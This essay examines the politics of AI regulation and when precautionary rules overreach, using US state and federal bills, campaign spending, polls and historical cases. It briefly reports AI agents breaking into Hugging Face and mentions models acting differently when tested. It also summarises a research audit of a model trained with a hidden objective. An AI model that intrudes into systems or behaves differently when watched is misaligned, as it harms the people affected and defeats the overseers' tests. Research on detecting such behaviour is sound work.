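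In 2019 Milan began to ban older, more polluting cars from most of the city. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Italo Colantone, Livio Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed owners of banned cars and owners of similar cars that were still allowed. The owners of banned cars were 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, a right-wing populist party, in the next election, though they had not turned against environmentalism in general. Owners who received compensation from the local government were no more likely than others to switch to Lega. People who apply for compensation may differ from those who don't, so the money might not explain all of this, but the result fits the idea that voters were angry about bearing an unfair cost.

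Compensation reduces opposition only if people believe it will cover their losses. After France's Yellow Vest protests against higher fuel taxes, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people for *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022). They asked about a carbon tax whose revenue would be returned to every adult in equal shares. About 70% of households would have gained, but only about 14% of respondents expected to, and roughly 70% rejected the tax.

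These studies concern measures that ordinary voters could see from their homes or that cost them a noticeable amount of money. A test that adds $4 to the annual price of an AI service is unlikely to change many votes, so opposition would come mainly from companies. A rule withdrawing a model that millions of people already used would be much more like the Milan ban.

### SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

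SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, was the main early test of AI politics. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Before it passed, its author, Scott Wiener, made large concessions, dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed.

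In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Legislators could examine the evidence for this argument whatever they thought of his motives. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that drew on the work of experts Newsom had convened. Gradualists can point out that the lighter bill became law, though their critics can reply that Wiener had also moderated the first bill before Newsom vetoed it.

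Opponents of state regulation also overreached. They wanted preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but by seeking a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, they got nothing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strip the moratorium from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin exaggerates the hostility, because senators who had favoured the moratorium voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

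President Trump then tried to get much of the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws his administration considered "onerous".

The White House also opposed a very modest bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator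 in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Utah Republicans may have preferred him for other reasons, but proposing the bill did not keep him from winning.

Light rules can still meet opposition, as HB 286 did. It was about as light as the laws Amodei was recommending that winter, and the White House did not ask Fiefia to make it lighter. Trump wanted a single national standard, so he objected to the state making any rule. Weakening such a rule reduces protection without removing the objection.

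The industry's case for preemption also includes an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If the estimate were right, state laws would be an enormously expensive precaution. But Broadband Breakfast notes that it depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Legislators should have independent economists test those assumptions and give the estimate little weight until then. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the group had asked him to veto it.

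### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments, which matter most to the AI race, both rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, Alberto reports that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance.

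Their refusals are an obstacle to any common limit, but they are also some evidence about whether a slowdown would work. If China continues at full speed, an American pause reduces the danger by less than its supporters hope, so *r* in the break-even calculation is smaller. Alberto thought China was too far behind for this to matter much. That view was more plausible in September than in November, when Moonshot AI's new model came within a point of Astra on one index.

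Trump was open to some controls, since he signed the voluntary accord less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. The public was less hostile to a slowdown than either government. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast. Slightly under half of all adults thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China.

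### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry prepared for the 2026 elections by copying the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily against its critics in 2024. It worked mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

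The network's attacks may have affected policy before anyone voted. In late 2025, shortly after the network's first advertisements against Bores appeared, Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker version of his bill, according to its later article *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. That December she signed an amended act with lower maximum fines. The timing does not prove that the advertisements caused this, since the companies' arguments may have persuaded Hochul, or she may have wanted New York's law to match California's. If she mainly feared the industry's money, she conceded a year before voters showed how little they liked its cause.

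Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that the industry's attacks on Bores, its first target, had backfired by making a little-known candidate famous. But Bores lost the June primary by 39% to 35%. Money clearly doesn't fully explain his loss. His opponents in the network had spent about $8 million, while his supporters at Public First, a group that wants stricter regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic, had spent about $15 million.

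The victory had drawbacks for the industry. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that it mobilised supporters of AI safety, and that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million by Leading the Future. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives lower totals, based on official filings to 20 October, of roughly $39 million for the groups favouring safeguards and $34 million for the industry network. On either count, the supporters of regulation had at least as much money as this network, contrary to what Olson's theory would suggest. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, far more than either network.

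Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. These figures are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats and some of its winners may not vote as its donors hope. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. The election results also don't reflect the donors' advantage in blocking federal bills. A bill must get through the House, the Senate and the president, so the industry can stop it by winning at any one of these points.

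### What worried the voters

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's exit poll 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

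The margins were often large. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 20,000 American homes, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group that says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns across the country by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but even a much smaller ratio would show that well-funded campaigns can lose to local residents who are angry enough.

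The national result is easy to overinterpret. Voters named the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026). About nine in ten called the cost of living a major factor, and Trump's approval stood at 38%. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology. Data centres may have moved some votes, or voters who already disliked Trump's allies may have disliked their data centres as well.

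Most opponents of data centres did not have catastrophe in mind either. When the same survey asked respondents to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% utility bills. A *New York Times* and Siena poll in September had similar results, with 32% most worried about water or the environment, 18% expressing a general distrust of AI and 9% mentioning local jobs and the economy, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Electricity prices may matter more than these answers suggest. The share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026).

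Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) gives the clearest sign that opposition to data centres and concern about AI are separate. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points to 61%. Over the same months, the share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly stayed at 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68%. The separation is not complete, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres.

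Many people do worry about losing control of AI when pollsters ask directly. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and answering a poll doesn't require people to give up one goal for the other.

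The difference matters to anyone counting on these voters to support a precaution. A family worried about its electricity bill might be satisfied if developers paid for their own power. By August, Trump had persuaded technology companies to pledge to do that, though Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* judged the pledge too little and too late to stop prices rising. A truck driver worried about his job might want retraining, or a limit on driverless trucks. If they got what they wanted, both might lose interest in AI policy, while the risk of catastrophe would be unchanged. Advocates of safety rules can campaign alongside these voters, but they can't assume that 80% of Trenton wants developers to run a $5 million test.

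### Asking for too much and conceding too early

Advocates can ask for so much that they get nothing, as the supporters of the ten-year moratorium did. They can also weaken a proposal in advance to appease opponents who would have lost anyway, or who will fight the weaker version just as hard. Which mistake is worse depends largely on what happens after a defeat and on whether a weak law leads to a stronger one.

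Suppose someone puts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1%. By their estimate, a strict rule requiring the $2 billion precaution described earlier has a net benefit of $8 billion a year. A mild rule costs $0.2 billion and cuts the risk by a fiftieth, for a net benefit of $1.8 billion a year. The strict rule has a 10% chance of passing, and the mild one has an 80% chance. The table gives the expected net benefit of each over five years.

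| Strategy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Propose the mild rule and stop there | $7.2 billion |
| Propose the strict rule, with no second chance if it fails | $4.0 billion |
| Propose the strict rule, then the mild one a year later if it fails | $9.2 billion |
| Propose the mild rule, with a one in four chance that lawmakers replace it with the strict rule after two years | $10.9 billion |

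These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. A strict proposal that will probably fail can be the better choice if its supporters can return the next year with a milder one. Starting with the mild rule is better if defeating a strict one would make any new proposal hard to pass for years, or if mild rules tend to become stricter over time.

Gradualists can point to California, where the light law passed and gave other states a model. They can also argue that a light rule wastes less if the sceptics turn out to be right, and that limited measures attract people who would reject a ban. In the *New York Times* and Siena poll, 56% favoured limits on AI data centres but 38% wanted to end their construction. Republicans such as Fiefia have sponsored transparency rules, and in June he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year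 freeze on state AI laws. A campaign for a complete halt might not have united such a group.

People who wanted stronger measures answer that moderation took time the country could not spare. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. SB 53 came into force almost two years later, in January 2026, without the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required from that month. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. An audit might well have missed the weakness they used, but no law required one. Amodei himself asked for transparency in January and decided by June that it was not enough. If a strict law takes as long to pass as a light one, people who start with the light one wait twice as long for the strict one. California's light law may have limited later laws as well as giving them a starting point, since Hochul moved New York's bill closer to it.

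Some of these critics now want to stop frontier development. In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, and predicted that political support for unrestrained AI would collapse suddenly. As a campaigner, he has an interest in predicting success, but a CNBC poll found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress had passed rules, while 32% wanted them to continue.

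Predictions of opposition deserve some distrust, whoever makes them. *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (Change Research, 2026) reports that 65% of voters supported building data centres across the country in March 2025 and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, about 36% supported it and 53% opposed it. A politician who planned a campaign around the earlier figures would have been badly wrong within 13 months. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make his state the centre of AI development, stopped issuing new data-centre permits in 2026 but still lost his office. Amodei's prediction that heavy rules would provoke a damaging backlash remains largely untested because no American government has passed such rules.

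Congress now faces the same choice with the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the largest developers. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Republican and industry support depended on this provision. Two weeks after the midterms, Trahan changed the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. If Congress had passed the July version over the summer, supporters of state regulation would have given up a great deal to satisfy opponents who were about to lose the House and Senate.

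Trahan may still need those opponents. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not accepted her changes by the end of November. From January the Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. Its main aims include protecting children, keeping electricity costs down and respecting intellectual property. A bill built around those aims might well pass and help voters worried about electricity costs, but it could do almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

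## When does precaution become overreach?

A precaution overreaches when it costs more, covers more or lasts longer than the evidence and its purpose justify, even if it won enough votes to pass. Lawmakers have to decide on the evidence they have at the time, so the absence of the feared harm does not show that they overreached, although critics often allege this years later. Likewise, a homeowner has not wasted the insurance premium just because the house never burned down.

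In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The expected epidemic did not occur. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, classify the programme as a false alarm but doubt that it was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

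The expected savings support the decision to fund the $135 million vaccination programme. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion in illness, deaths and lost work. If vaccination would have halved a similar loss, the programme was worth its cost once the chance of a pandemic passed 7%. Scientists at the time had never seen a new flu strain appear without causing a major epidemic.

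Critics have a better objection, which does not depend on how the winter turned out, that the advisory committee never properly discussed making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared. One government adviser had suggested this, but the head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. Officials also pressed on after a British experiment in which the virus gave four of six volunteers only minor symptoms.

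### Five tests to apply in advance

Lawmakers can judge a rule by five criteria before they know the outcome. Most of the criteria have a counterpart in the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which set out how the European Commission, the European Union's executive, would use the principle. The table shows how the criteria apply to the $5 million AI test and the six-week wait from earlier examples.

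| Test | Question about the AI rule | Nearest principle in the Commission's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The rule reduces the stated risk | Do the tests find dangerous models, and must developers act on the results? | Examining the benefits and costs of acting and not acting |
| No cheaper rule would do as well | Would a two-week wait protect people equally? | Proportionality, including less restrictive alternatives |
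| The scope matches the danger | Are equally dangerous models exempt, or harmless ones included? | Non-discrimination and consistency |
| Lawmakers can end it | Who reviews the rule, and what evidence would lead them to repeal it? | Review in the light of new science |
| The body imposing it has the authority | Did the legislature give the regulator this power? | None listed, though the courts can review the measures |

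The European Commission asks for measures proportional to the "chosen level of protection", and it treats choosing that level as a political decision. A government with an extremely strict target could therefore call an extremely strict rule proportional. The Commission limits this by ruling out zero risk as a goal and by requiring decision-makers to consider costs, although it gives health more weight than economic considerations.

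Its guidance on when to end a rule is also loose. Measures should last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high, so a rule could stay in force indefinitely if researchers never settle the question. Some legislators prefer sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless they renew it.

A rule can do well on the other tests and still fail because the regulator lacks the authority to make it. In November 2021 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration ordered employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. The agency expected the order to save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Supreme Court blocked it in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) because Congress had authorised the agency to regulate workplace dangers, not public health in general. A regulator that stretched an old law to license AI models could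 lose in court for the same reason.

Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. Congress has the authority to impose this wait and could repeal it. But the wait reduces the risk only if people use the time to study the model, and a wait that ended when independent evaluators finished their work might protect people equally well at a lower cost.

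### Rules that create other risks

Graham and Wiener use the term "countervailing risk" for a danger that people create by acting against another one. Early airbags, for example, saved adults but killed some children. Wiener (2020) writes in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that regulators miss such risks partly because an agency usually has one mission and limited legal powers, and because the people who would suffer the side effects often have no voice in the decision.

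Regulators can sometimes reduce both risks at once. With airbags, the solution was to put children in the back seat and design airbags that adjust to the occupant. In the 1970s, American officials faced a similar choice over nitrites, which protect bacon from the bacteria that cause botulism but can form carcinogens in the body. They required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Nitrite residues in cured meat eventually fell by about 80%, with no loss of protection against botulism.

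The dispute over nuclear power is much harder to settle. Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and gas. If safety rules stopped utilities from building reactors, they may have caused many deaths. John Graham, Wiener's coauthor, argues that precaution after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island halted new reactor construction in the United States and left the country dependent on fossil fuels.

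Hansen and Tickner reply that utilities had begun delaying reactors years before the accident. Of 191 planned or unfinished reactors, they had delayed 57 by September 1974. Fourteen months later, they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The rules may still be partly to blame, because regulation may be one reason reactors cost so much. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that the cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but that safety rules explained only part of the rise.

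Japan offers more direct evidence. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, its nuclear plants stopped operating and utilities burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. They attribute a projected 130 radiation deaths and about 1,232 evacuation deaths to the accident itself. Extrapolated to the whole country, their estimates suggest that higher prices killed more people within four years than the accident did.

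However, Japan closed its other reactors to prevent another accident, so the deaths caused by the closures should be compared with those another accident would have caused. On these figures, the closures saved lives overall only if Japan would otherwise have had an accident as deadly as Fukushima more than once every four years. That seems very unlikely, though a much worse accident would change this result, and deaths are not the only harm. The researchers later dropped from their abstract the claim that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident, but they kept the finding about cold weather.

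Precautions against AI can also create risks of their own. A delay, for example, can leave defenders without a better tool or let a less careful developer take the lead. Wiener thinks the case for acting early is strongest for threats to civilisation, because nobody could learn from the experience. But he thinks governments still have to check whether a precaution against one catastrophe makes another more likely.

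### Tests that do not improve safety

Safety theatre is a precaution that looks protective but does little. For decades, until 2010, New Jersey required drivers to have their cars inspected for faults such as worn brakes. Alex Hoagland and Trevor Woolley's *It's No Accident* (2018) compared the state's later crashes with those in a weighted combination of other states and found no significant increase in accidents caused by mechanical failure. Such accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small effect, but the inspections had taken up drivers' time and public money without a benefit that the study could detect.

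A useless AI test could do more harm than a useless car inspection, because a passing result might lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The model might also behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

Before regulators require a test, they can try it out by giving evaluators models with known faults. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's weights or training data, failed. This was one exercise with one model, but it suggests that legally required outside tests could be mostly for show if testers had no more access than an ordinary customer.

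### Rules that protect established companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its advantage. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. An established company may even welcome an expensive rule if the rule costs its rivals more.

American toy safety is a good example, because the danger was real. In 2007 Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, had to recall toys coated with lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that required independent laboratories to test children's products, but allowed companies to use their own laboratories if they protected the staff from pressure. In 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's. Small toymakers had no laboratories, so they had to pay outside ones. If a test costs $1,000, it adds $10 to the cost of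 each toy for a workshop that makes 100, but only one cent for a factory that makes 100,000.

The rule could favour Mattel even if the company had not planned it that way. Congress partly corrected the problem in 2011 by easing the testing requirements for makers with annual sales of $1 million or less, but only for products they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer. The revenue threshold in California's and New York's AI laws serves a similar purpose.

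Governments can use precaution to protect whole industries. The European Commission wrote its guidance partly to stop countries from using precaution as disguised protectionism. In *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, Stone (2001) reports the same worry, that countries could present barriers against foreign competitors as health measures while the principle remained vague.

### Rules that outlive their reason

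In 1977, after scientists found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, American regulators proposed to ban the sweetener. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label while research continued, an arrangement it meant to be temporary but renewed repeatedly. By the early 1980s, large studies of people had found no clear link with cancer, and scientists later concluded that saccharin causes tumours in rats by a process that does not matter in humans. Congress removed the label in 2000.

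Hansen and Tickner consider the saccharin label reasonable when Congress introduced it, since nobody could have known then that the results in rats were misleading. The label stayed in place too long. It did only modest harm because people could still buy saccharin, whereas a ban of the same length would have deprived them of it for more than two decades.

### How often are alarms false?

Hansen and Tickner tried to measure this kind of error for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting against a minor or nonexistent risk. They counted a case as a false alarm only if officials had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. They looked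 for that evidence first in reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critic looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting against one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
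| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other false alarms were swine flu, the reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a plan to grow extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease did as much damage as it had in 1970. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

Their figures cannot support so broad a conclusion. Four cases out of 88 is about 5%, but if all 32 unsettled risks proved harmless, the share would rise to 41%. A larger problem is that they began with accusations, most from a handful of authors, so the 5% measures only how often those accusers were right by a strict standard. Estimating how often precautionary rules are mistaken would require a random sample of rules. The claim that late action is more common has the same problem, because the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* consists of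 cases of late action that its editors selected. The editors did invite industry to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but found none suitable.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticises the verdicts. He objects that the researchers labelled some risks real although nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that others might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that anyone could try.

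The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided one of these problems by using an earlier researcher's list of 31 public alarms from 1948 to 1971. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he judged 18 of them valid and 13 not. His result does not contradict the other count, because he assessed warnings rather than regulations. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference.

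AI warnings are hard to place by that standard because some come from university research and others from companies that study their own products and announce the results. None of the alarms in either list was about a danger that could end civilisation, so they are a poor guide to how often warnings of that kind come true.

### Asbestos and modified crops

The harm done by too much or too little precaution matters more than how often each mistake happens. A British factory inspector reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, and a government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the workers it examined. The rules that followed covered only some factory jobs, and Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, can take 40 years or more to appear, so it was still killing over 2,000 people a year in Britain in the early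 2020s.

Lead in petrol had a similar history. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* estimates that until the 1970s leaded petrol cost European countries the equivalent of 4–6% of their national income each year by harming children's intelligence and reducing their later earnings. The estimate depends heavily on how much weight economists give to future earnings. But a ban would have met the test about scope and cost fairly easily, because less harmful additives were available. Oil companies passed them over because nobody could patent them.

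Asbestos later led to the opposite mistake. After Congress passed a law on asbestos in schools in 1986, many American school districts removed it from their walls, although the law did not directly require this. The free-market group FEE puts the cost at several billion dollars a year and reports that removal often left more asbestos in the air than before. By 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency was advising that removal was often not the best course. The review of 88 cases correctly counts asbestos in schools as a real risk. But it defines a false alarm by whether the hazard existed, so it leaves out sensible fears that lead to harmful remedies.

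Restrictions on genetically modified crops may themselves have done great harm. Several European governments had some reason for caution when they blocked new approvals in 1999. Stone points out that such organisms had almost no track record, so nobody could confidently list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Hansen and Tickner placed modified organisms among the unsettled cases, but by 2016 a committee of the American national academies had reviewed hundreds of studies for *Genetically Engineered Crops* and found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than others.

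Precaution may have done harm by delaying Golden Rice, a variety modified to provide vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to a decade's delay. Regulation was only part of the cause, because early versions contained little vitamin A and breeders struggled to match the yields of ordinary rice. The Philippines approved the crop in 2021, but in 2024 a court stopped farmers from growing it commercially, citing the lack of scientific agreement about its safety.

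Some writers defend caution by arguing that a missed danger usually does more harm than a false alarm, as was true of asbestos. But the National Academies say that erring on the side of caution is protective only under certain conditions. Two of them are that the precaution gives up few other opportunities and that it removes the hazard without creating significant new ones. Precaution against Golden Rice fails the first condition, and so would a precaution that delayed a cure found with the help of AI.

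### Do AI companies promote fear to win favourable rules?

Some critics think the alarm about AI is a form of regulatory capture. They often cite the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which explains why some American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supplied the moral argument, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained when the shops closed. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that the bootleggers in AI are executives who would profit if regulation shielded them from competition with startups and free, openly available models. Andreessen has an interest too, since his firm invests in startups and helps fund the campaign against AI regulation.

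Many warnings come from people who would not gain from regulation, which is not what we would expect if the charge were right. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and most of the researchers who gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster had no frontier company to protect. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His fear therefore predates the company's market position, although it may later have helped him recruit staff and raise money.

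If the charge is right, we would also expect leading companies to seek rules that small rivals cannot afford. The best evidence for this is that Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, and the draft bill it promoted in Congress was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's president helped finance candidates who opposed strict regulation. This looks more like an effort to keep rules light than to keep startups out. Light national rules could still suit large companies, particularly if those rules displaced stricter state laws.

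A company that only pretended to fear catastrophic risks would avoid bearing much of the cost of safety itself. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay are therefore evidence that the two companies' fears are sincere, but only modest evidence, because a reputation for caution can attract customers and investors. Critics should say in advance what would change their minds, because if they treat support for a rule as regulatory capture and opposition to it as greed, nothing a company does could count against their view.

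Even proof that a company supported a rule out of self-interest would not settle whether the rule is justified. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, when it endorsed international limits on them in 1986. It was also well placed to sell the substitutes, and historians disagree about how much that influenced its decision. But chemists established the damage by measuring the atmosphere, and their measurements did not depend on whether DuPont stood to gain or lose from the limits.

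Legislators can use a company's interest in a proposal to decide which details to check. If a large developer proposes a licence, they can look at whether it covers small models that pose little danger, who owns the approved testing laboratories, and whether the developer already meets every requirement. They can then change the clauses that only exclude rivals and keep those that make dangerous models safer.

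## How can rules limit the burden while evidence is still coming in?

Lawmakers cannot always tell in advance which parts of a rule will prove excessive, but they can write it so that it costs little if sceptics of the risk are right and becomes stricter if they are wrong. In recent AI laws and bills, they have tried to do this by exempting small developers, asking for information before prescribing safeguards, reserving the heaviest duties for models that prove dangerous in tests, setting dates for review and sometimes having taxpayers pay for testing. These measures relieve different people, and some shift costs or danger onto others.

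### Thresholds for computing power and size

The simplest way to limit the burden on a company is to exempt it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 7,900 years to do that many. A developer with 100,000 such chips would take 29 days and, at $2 an hour per chip, pay about $140 million. The threshold therefore exempts universities, hobbyists and most startups without anyone having to judge how dangerous their models are.

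California and New York use the same number in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may add smaller models that it considers just as risky.

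Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could build an equally capable model for about $17 million, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss it. The FRONTIER Act requires the responsible official to consider such advances when reviewing the threshold every two years, but allows the official only to raise it. The official could therefore exempt more developers but could not extend the law to equally dangerous models below the current threshold.

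The bill also sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
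| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

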